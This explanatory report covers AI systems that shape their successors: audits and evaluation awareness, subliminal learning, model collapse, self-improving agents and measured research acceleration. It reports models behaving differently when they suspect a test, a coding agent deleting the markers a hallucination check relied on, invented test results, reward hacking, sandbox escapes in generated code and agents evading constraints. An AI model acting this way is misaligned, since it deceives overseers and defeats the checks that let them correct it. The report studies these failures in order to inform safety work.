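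In its automated assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic found little misaligned behaviour, which includes deceiving users and helping them with misuse. The level was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. A comparison with an earlier model is more reliable than a single score, since a judge that is always too strict or too lenient distorts both results equally. But the comparison can't reveal a fault that the judge is unable to detect, because both models will then look fine.

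Researchers can also use audits of this kind to judge training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested training methods that AI agents had designed to reduce bad behaviour. One of the tests was Petri, an audit run by AI systems, and the best methods still worked in its long conversations.

The tested model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an AI judge scored each audit transcript using readings of the model's internal activity. The judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea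 of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Evaluation awareness can make an audit understate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, all of them among the 57% where awareness did not shape a choice. The rate within that group is 1/0.57, or about 1.75%. If the model would have misbehaved equally often in the other scenarios had it believed they were real, the true rate is also about 1.75%. It could be higher if the scenarios that tempt a model most also look the most artificial. But if awareness mainly affects harmless choices, the correction is small. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

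After release, models called classifiers read customers' requests and block those that look dangerous. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes miss dangerous ones, so developers have to choose which mistake they prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the classifiers will block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic also monitors its own agents, including during training and test runs. Developers use what these systems flag to help decide what to fix in the next version, so a fault that no monitor flags is more likely to remain.

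AI also takes part in the final assessment. The August report includes Claude's review of Anthropic's case that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable. Such a review can find gaps in the argument, but it is no more independent than Claude's review of its own code. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity tests.

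### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering synthetic data works only if an unwanted trait leaves some visible trace in the text. In 2025 Alex Cloud of Anthropic, Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI and their colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from text that contains no visible trace of it. They named this effect subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. Finally, the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

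Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that students trained on lists of numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher that preferred owls chose owls more than 60% of the time. Students of a neutral teacher chose them 12% of the time, so training on lists of numbers does not by itself explain the preference. The experimenters also found that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity.

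The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model, and some simple mathematics suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and training has since moved the teacher's weights by δ. Let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly *J*δ, and one small step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

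Δ = η · JᵀJδ

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives δ · Δ = η|Jδ|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or not at all, even if the outputs are only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so imitating the same numbers could push it anywhere.

This argument covers a single small step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from a small network for handwritten digits that the alignment lasts over many steps. The argument fits the owl experiment only loosely, because that teacher was given an extra instruction and its weights were not changed. The shared base may not be strictly necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits passed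 between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

Follow-up studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trace it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one set of runs, a student model's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% under the standard opening instruction it had trained with, but reached only 12.9% without that instruction. These results suggest that faults are unlikely to spread through subliminal learning in full-scale training. It is unclear whether they apply to GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models.

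The size of the effect also varies widely. Across five open models, Yanagisawa and colleagues found that lists of numbers raised the preference for the teacher's animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for a neutral teacher. The average rise was 9.1 points in the most affected model, and one model showed no rise.

When traits do pass from teacher to student, they may change. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's data changed a student's preference for each of 30 related answers. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. All the students were trained with LoRA and shared the teacher's starting weights. If faults transfer as these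 preferences did, a student could pass a test for the exact fault seen in its teacher even though a related fault had grown.

Paraphrasing the data often fails to stop the transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with a penalty for drifting from the base model, which started strong and faded to zero by the end of training. It cut the average rise from 3.0 points to 0.2 with lists of numbers, and from 3.3 points to 0.85 with mathematics solutions. Training on the mathematics solutions with the penalty kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics, although one model, Llama-3-8B, lost 7.3 points of accuracy. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% by restraining training along the direction associated with a trait. Methods that target a particular trait are less useful against traits that nobody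 has noticed.

### Model collapse

Synthetic data can also damage a model by leaving things out. Suppose one document in a thousand describes a rare disease, and a model that has learned this proportion writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them describes the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A successor trained only on documents that omit the disease can't learn about it, and each later generation could lose other rare subjects in the same way.

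This is one cause of model collapse, which *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes as performance that worsens with each training cycle until the model is useless. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) finds that it usually appears within a few generations when too little fresh real data enters each cycle. But the experiments behind this warning often use extreme conditions. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) cites work on image generators that lost rare kinds of image after five to ten generations of training only on their own output. Its own experiments, which train language models on at most 50% synthetic data for one to three rounds, are closer to ordinary practice.

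The usual reply is that developers don't throw away their real data. If they add synthetic documents to the original collection, the page about the rare disease is still there in every generation. Fresh data help too. As a simplified model, suppose each generation adds a new error ε, and a share α of its training data is fresh and real. If the successor inherits the remaining share of the old error, then

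e(k+1) = (1 − α) · e(k) + ε

and the error settles at ε/α. With 10% fresh data, it stops at ten times the error of one generation. With none, it keeps growing. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses the same kind of mixture in detail for diffusion models, a type often used to generate images.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing real and synthetic data is enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse persists even with mixed data. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Some researchers say a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would if trained on the same amount of real data. A model trained on a mixture can meet that definition even if it remains stable over many generations.

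The practical difficulty for a company is knowing what data it has. Keeping real data, checking answers and correcting errors between generations all work in some settings, but *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that each assumes the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text or has reliable labels. A company meets those conditions for data it generated itself, but may meet none of them for text collected from the web, much of which is now written by AI.

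### Whether small faults compound

Anthropic says the rare misalignment of today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood. The subliminal-learning researchers similarly warned that one misaligned model could affect later versions even after developers removed the obvious signs from its data. Both describe possibilities. The experiments on inherited traits measured one step, from a teacher model to a student model, and most used small models and deliberately planted traits.

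Taken alone, that step suggests the preference would fade over successive models. The students went from choosing owls 12% of the time to 60%, which is about 55% of the possible increase if the teacher always chose owls. If each student then taught another and the same fraction carried over, the rate would fall to about 38% and then 26%. The effect also mostly depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, which they no longer do when a company starts a new pretraining run from random weights. Subliminal transfer is therefore a greater concern among models built from one base than between separate pretraining runs.

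A fault grows only if something strengthens it between generations, as a biased grader can. In the worked example, the grader's choices were 5 percentage points from an even split, and after 30 rounds the model's answers were 46 points from one. If that model became the next grader and its judgments were as biased as its answers, the next round of training would start from a far larger bias. If it wrote confidently but still judged fairly, the growth would stop there. Safety tests can also stop it, unless the model that runs them has the same fault and scores it as normal.

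None of the experiments described here combines data generation, grading and testing over several generations of models. Researchers could do this with small models. They would plant a known fault in one model, have it write training data for a successor, then have it grade and test that successor, and repeat the cycle five or ten times. A second chain, graded by people or an unrelated model, would show how much of any growth in the fault came from the grader. Systems that generate data to update their own weights would be a natural place to begin, since one model is already the teacher, the student and sometimes the judge.

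## AI systems that rewrite their own code, data or weights

Commercial models shape their successors through data, grades and tests, but people still decide when to train the next model. Some research systems change themselves directly, without that decision. Most can edit only their scaffold, while a few can update their weights. These experiments are tiny compared with developing a commercial model, but they provide the most direct evidence on whether a system that improves itself also gets better at improving itself.

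### From proof to testing

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest design, the Gödel machine. It may rewrite any of its own software, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will help. If *u* measures success at the goal its designers set, and E stands for the expected value, the machine makes a change only when it can prove that

E[*u* | make the change] > E[*u* | leave the code alone]

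According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the machine may even rewrite the part of itself that searches for proofs, as long as it first proves that the change is beneficial. But the benefit is relative to *u*, so if the designers specify the goal badly, the proof guarantees only that the machine will pursue a bad goal more effectively.

Proofs of this kind are out of reach for systems built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding a test-running tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would have to cover how billions of weights respond to the new tool. It is far easier to add the tool, try the agent on a few hundred programming tasks and count the successes.

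Practical systems therefore test their changes. But a bad change can pass the tests, and later versions then build on the mistake.

### Code that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself:

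I(t) = I(t−1)[û, I(t−1), L]

Here I(t) is the improver after *t* rounds and L is the language model, which never changes. The score û is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on a set of practice tasks, so an improver counts as better if it makes other programs better.

The practice task was to work out a hidden rule from examples, some wrongly labelled. With GPT-4, the average score rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 wrote improvers that kept several good solutions at once, or that tried bolder ideas early and safer ones as the budget ran out. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the scores fell. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5's ideas were often sensible, but its code was too simple or wrong, and the faulty improver then had to write the next one. This kind of loop compounds errors as readily as gains, so it needs a fairly capable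 model to start with.

The 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a whole coding agent. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, then repeats five steps.

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Have a model read the parent's test logs and propose a feature to add.
3. Let the parent edit its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
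4. Test the child on a coding benchmark, first on 10 tasks and then on more if it does well.
5. Keep the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

When choosing a parent, the loop favours agents that score well and have few children. In a simplified version, an agent's chance of being chosen might be proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine children would get 0.50 / 10, or 0.05. One that solves 30% and has none would get 0.30, so the loop would be six times as likely to choose it.

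Keeping weaker agents was useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned to view and replace a few lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task, then have a model pick the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

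Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent made every edit, even after the system had produced better ones. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In another version, the system had no archive and always built on its latest agent, so one bad edit made all later progress harder. The full system beat both versions on each benchmark.

The evolved scaffold helped more when Zhang, Hu and colleagues switched to a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. This result, which covers only one generation of models, is evidence against the common objection that such gains are temporary because better models need less scaffolding. The researchers accept that the objection is partly true of current coding benchmarks.

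### How an agent gamed a hidden check

The same team then tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes claimed to have run tests it had not run, and even made up the results. To detect this, the researchers had the software record a special marker each time a tool actually ran. If the marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

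One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check missed the fault, which was still there. Another agent scored 1.67 honestly, partly by deleting invented tool results from the output.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and gaming was more common when the agents could see it. But the check relied on records that passed through code the agents could edit. Protecting a scoring test therefore requires protecting the records it uses as well as its code.

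### Editing the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed method to decide what to change. It also relies on its benchmark testing programming, the same skill it uses to modify itself, so an agent that improves on the benchmark should also get better at editing its own program. Getting better at a task such as reviewing papers doesn't bring this advantage.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence by putting two agents into one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. Starting from a single call to a model, the system reached 71% accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted a paper. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero on this task in its median run. A version adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, but the difference between this and the 71% result was not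 statistically significant.

The meta agent also added tools to keep records for its own use, which nobody had told it to do. One tracked scores across generations to show which changes had lasted. Another kept written notes, including a diagnosis that one agent was too harsh on papers and a plan to combine that agent's reasoning with the better balance of another.

The starting score of zero on paper review makes the progress look larger than it was. The first agent failed because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the early improvement came only from getting the format right.

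Other successors change different parts of the loop. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of all its descendants instead of its own score. This suits a search for good ancestors, because an agent can be excellent at fixing bugs but poor at redesigning itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

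### AIDE² and its eight-day run

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, rewrites an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model, with a fixed amount of money for each task. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code, and software keeps the rewrite if the research agent's average grade goes up. The research agent sees one set of scores as it works, but the grade comes from data it never sees.

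The system ran unattended for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites. It kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more complete runs kept two and four rewrites.

The first agent always built on its best solution so far. The final one divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the typical task. This lowers the cost of each prompt, so the agent can try more ideas on the same budget.

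Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent beat the original on all four. It also did much better than the staff-built agent on programming contests (1,790 to 1,511) and weather forecasting, though the forecasting result comes from only three runs per agent. On the other two benchmarks, the gap between the final and staff-built agents was small enough to be noise.

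Cheating also fell, although the system had not selected for this. The researchers asked agents to speed up GPU kernels, then checked whether the gains survived in real training code. The share of cases that counted as reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the staff-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so the difference between the final agent and the staff-built one was three cases.

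In one rewrite, the agent added a patch to stop a task's scoring script from crashing whenever a single test case failed. The repair was helpful, but it also showed that the agent's code could affect how its work was scored. The same access might have allowed a patch that inflated the score.

AIDE² is also less recursive than its description suggests. In the eight-day run, the staff-built agent made every edit, and each accepted rewrite became the code it edited in the next round. The run shows that one AI research agent can repeatedly improve a similar agent. Testing whether the improved agent is also better at improving agents required a separate experiment.

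### Sakana's programme

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. The company plans to build models designed for agents, then use them for automated research. In the third phase, agents would write, test and verify the code of the models they run on. In the fourth and final phase, the company would spread the technology to countries and institutions with modest computing budgets.

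Much of Sakana AI's existing work is on AI that improves other programs. Its ShinkaEvolve system solved an optimisation problem in only 150 attempts. The company hopes that such efficient methods will make up for Japan's smaller supply of compute. This is more plausible for scaffolds than for large models, because a single test of a new way to train a large model can take a lot of compute, even if the system chooses the test well.

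The company also reports that, in its two years of experiments, some self-modifications passed benchmarks but then failed in real use, and some agents found ways around their constraints. It calls these problems central to the engineering of self-improvement, not rare exceptions.

### Changing the weights

A better scaffold helps a model use its existing abilities, but it can't give the model a new skill the way training can. Some systems go further and update their own weights, usually by training on data they generate themselves.

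STaR (2022) trains a model on its own correct solutions to a set of problems, then uses the updated model to write the next batch of solutions. If the model gets a problem wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer and prompts it to write reasoning that leads to that answer. Without this step, a model that failed every problem would have no solutions to train on.

SPIN, published in 2024, trains a model to distinguish human examples from text that its previous version wrote. As the model improves, its text becomes harder to tell apart from the human examples. Huxiu points out that the human examples limit how good the model can get, because they are its target. In both systems, people choose the problems or the examples, and neither system has to become better at designing its own training.

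In SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), the model is given new material, writes training examples based on it, and then trains on them. It can also choose settings for the update, such as the learning rate. A further round of reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing examples that improve its performance after the update. Because SEAL trains the skill of producing useful updates, it is closer to recursive improvement than a system that only collects correct answers.

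The main difficulty with updating a model's weights is forgetting. The same weights store old and new knowledge, so an update that teaches one thing can damage another. If each update preserved 95% of what the model learned from any earlier one, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the first lesson would remain after 20 more updates. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old material into each update, but this takes more compute and requires them to keep that material. A scaffold is much easier to protect because an engineer can restore an earlier version of its code.

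Srikanth and colleagues note that more recent systems change weights together with prompts or scaffold code. But the best-tested self-editing systems still leave the underlying model unchanged. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce a new model, but leave this for future work because of the computing it would require. Agents may also lack the ability. Huxiu reports that on a benchmark called AI4AI-Bench, most agents still did not modify the core learning algorithm.

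### A test for recursive gain

An improver that stays fixed can still produce a long series of gains, as the staff-built agent did in AIDE². A rising score therefore does not show that a system is getting better at making improvements. To detect recursive gain, researchers need to compare improvers directly.

They would give the old and the new improver identical copies of one starting system, the same base model and the same budget. Each improver would work on its copy, and the researchers would test the two results on tasks that neither had seen. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* writes the condition for success as

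J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀))

where L₀ is the common starting system, P and P′ are the old and new procedures, and J is the score of what they produce.

Both improvers need the same starting point because the first improvements are often the easiest. If the old improver started at 20% and the new one at 50%, the old one might gain more points even if it were the worse improver. The test should limit money or computing time as well as the number of attempts, since a new improver could otherwise get better results by using more of either on each attempt.

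In the strictest version of the comparison, the starting system would itself be an improver. The results would then show whether the new improver is better at building improvers, not only systems for other tasks. One success would not show acceleration, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with each new generation and see whether the advantage grows or shrinks.

Four of the studies made at least part of this comparison.

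| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Original and improved improver on five new tasks | Improved one did better on all five |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Improving agents as editors, or the original agent throughout | Improving editors did better on both benchmarks |
| Hyperagents | Original and evolved meta agent on a new task, with 50 rounds each | Gain of 0 with the original, 0.62 with the evolved one |
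| AIDE² | Staff-built and evolved agent as the outer editor, with 50 steps each | Final grades of 0.782 and 0.780 |

The Self-Taught Optimizer sometimes improved its improver substantially. On one logic problem, the original improver's solutions scored 21.2% and the improved one's scored 75.1%. But the tasks involved ordinary programs, not improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver can get better at these without getting better at improving itself. The comparison in the Darwin Gödel Machine does involve self-editing, and it suggests that better agents make better edits. However, it tested a series of changing editors against one fixed editor, so it doesn't show how much each generation improved on the last.

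The hyperagent experiment by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues comes closest to the full test. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and had them build agents to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original and evolved meta agents started from the same simple task agent. The median gain over five runs was 0.62 with the evolved meta agents and zero with the original.

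Formatting explains part of this gap too, because the simple task agent again scored zero by giving answers in the wrong form. An evolved meta agent that already corrected the format would have an immediate advantage. The researchers also ran a longer, 200-round experiment in which the meta agents could keep changing. Runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved meta agents had clearly learned something useful, but it seems to give them an early advantage rather than one that keeps growing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that progress gets harder near the top of a benchmark, so a small gap there may reflect a larger improvement than it appears to.

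Srikanth and colleagues call their version the "ignition test". They used the best agent from the first 50 steps of the eight-day run as the outer editor in three new runs, and kept the staff-built agent in that role in three others. The evolved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the staff-built one in about 40, but their final grades were almost equal. The researchers consider the result inconclusive.

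Three runs on each side can reliably detect only a very large difference. If grades vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, a study needs roughly 16(σ/*d*)² runs on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*. With three runs, *d* must be at least about 2.3σ. The team would need about 64 runs on each side to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and it had already found even a few more than three too expensive.

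The September survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found no proof of reliable acceleration anywhere in the field. One possible reason is that the ignition test is expensive. Several of these systems could have a small recursive gain that no one has paid for enough runs to detect.

### What the systems cannot change

People set limits on every one of these systems from outside. They choose the base model, the scoring test, the budget and the permissions.

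The frozen base model limits which changes the system can propose. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off whenever the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. An agent that writes Python can in principle produce any program, but in practice it can reach only those its model is likely to generate. New tools and notes may enlarge that set somewhat, but a better model could enlarge it much more.

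A fixed test also limits how much improvement can be measured, because once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish, further changes no longer affect its score. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a new method meant to get past this limit. Other researchers let the evaluators evolve along with the agents. But if the test changes in every generation, a higher score no longer proves that the agent is better. Researchers would still need a separate, fixed set of tasks to check for progress.

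The budget is a firm limit as long as people control the account that pays, but permissions depend on how well the software enforces them. In the Self-Taught Optimizer experiments, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new versions of the improver, and 0.42% of them appeared to run code outside the sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain it. Comments in the generated code included reasons such as efficiency. When the code included a warning, the rate was 0.46%. The warning offered no measurable protection, so later systems need isolation that the agent's own code can't switch off.

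The six tests for separating assisted research from autonomous self-modification give similar answers for most of the systems.

| Test | Self-Taught Optimizer | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE² | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Improver program | Agent's code | Agent's code and its editing method | Research agent's code | Weights |
| Who set the goal | People | People | People | People | People |
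| Who proposed it | Model, through the improver | The agent | The agent | A staff-built agent | The model |
| Who judges it | Software, on practice tasks | Software, using records the agent can edit | Software, on fixed tests | Software, on hidden data | Software, after the update |
| Who approves it | Nobody during the run | Nobody during the run | Nobody during the run | Nobody during the run | Nobody during the run |
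| Carries over? | Yes, to the next improver | Yes, to the agent's descendants | Yes, including the editing method | Only into the code under revision | Yes, if the update stays |

These systems already meet the definition of autonomous self-modification, because their changes take effect without anyone choosing or approving them. The exception is AIDE², where the editor never changed. The systems' effects are modest because they can change so little. Much the same loop would be far more consequential if a company gave an agent the same freedom over the training of its main model.

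Researchers disagree about how soon that could work. Jeff Clune, who helped create both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents, gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). Clune is also a founder of Recursive, which has raised more than $650 million to build such AI. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford and then joined OpenAI, is less sure that it will happen at all. Yang told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". The loop may stop after one round if an AI can't check whether its new version is better.

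## How much AI speeds up AI research, and whether the gains compound

Experiments on self-editing agents can test whether one improved system helps build the next, but only at a small scale. For a company that trains leading models, the practical question is how much faster those models improve because AI helps build them. People usually answer with a single multiple, such as 2x or 10x, but these multiples often measure different things.

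Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. If a researcher with AI finishes in one day what used to take four, the labour uplift is 4. Acceleration is how many times faster a company's models improve than they did in a stated earlier period. If the models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 15, the acceleration is 1.5. The two figures can differ at the same company because researchers still have to wait for experiments, and the models also depend on how much compute the company buys. A company can also accelerate with no labour uplift by getting more chips.

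### What researchers report about themselves

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, reports that the median respondent to Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey said AI had multiplied their output by four. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that, by November, the company's internal models provided about a twelvefold uplift.

These figures are weak evidence. The March survey was a Slack poll of 130 people, and Redwood Research asked Anthropic to disclose the question and how long people spent on it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

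People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR randomly chose whether 16 open-source developers could use AI tools on each of their tasks. METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers estimated that it had saved them about 20% of the time.

The 19% figure is out of date, since the trial tested tools from early 2025. Newer trial data in a February progress report (METR, 2026) pointed to a real speed-up. But this kind of trial has become hard to run because many developers no longer want to work without AI. If the people who gain the most refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate the gain. The developers' error about their own speed is still a useful warning, though Kwa thinks some of it came from inexperience with AI, which would not apply at Anthropic.

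An accurately reported gain in speed can also overstate the gain in useful work. Suppose a researcher used to spend a week on one analysis. With AI, the researcher finishes it in two days and spends the other three on a dashboard and extra charts that would have taken four weeks by hand. The researcher now does five weeks of work in one, a fivefold gain in speed. But if the dashboard and charts are together worth half as much as the analysis, the week's work is worth only 1.5 times as much as before.

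METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. On three differently worded questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. In the two cases where the researchers could see the finished work, they were confident that the person had overstated the gain. Most of the people METR emailed never replied, so the sample may lean towards people with strong feelings about AI.

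Kwa avoids self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. The method treats research output as a product of coding and everything else, each weighted by the share of time it took before AI. If coding took a share β of the time, code output has risen by a factor *M* and AI gives no help with anything else, the labour uplift is

U = *M*^β

With β at one half and *M* at 8, U is about 2.8. This result depends heavily on whether a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, which is Kwa's rough central estimate from the 2025 trial, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and U falls to about 2.1. Kwa settles on a U of roughly 2.5 for coding agents alone and notes that others at METR disagree.

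| Estimate | Whom it covers | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, March 2026 | Anthropic | 4 |
| Informal staff reports, by November 2026 | Anthropic | About 12 |
| METR's survey, speed | Technical workers generally | 3 |
| METR's survey, value | Technical workers generally | 1.4 to 2 |
| Kwa, from code output in spring 2026 | Anthropic | About 2.5 |
| Redwood Research's guess, spring 2026 | Anthropic | About 1.55 |

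Some of this spread exists because agents improved a lot between March and November. But even the estimates for the spring range from 1.55 to 4, and there is no outside measurement of individual researchers to show which is most accurate.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company can measure acceleration by looking at how fast its models' scores rise, so no one has to imagine working without AI. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, in the most detailed outside study of the question so far.

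Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

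METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks contain, at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

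| Calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The 1.4 figure is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they would account for part of the apparent acceleration.

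The choice of models also matters because Anthropic uses some models internally that it has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that scores for public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with growth otherwise at the old rate, but the internal models make that explanation hard to maintain. It is still possible that scores both jumped and began rising faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The steeper slope matters more for forecasts because the jump may never recur.

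METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also put AI's contribution at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

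METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the argument for the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

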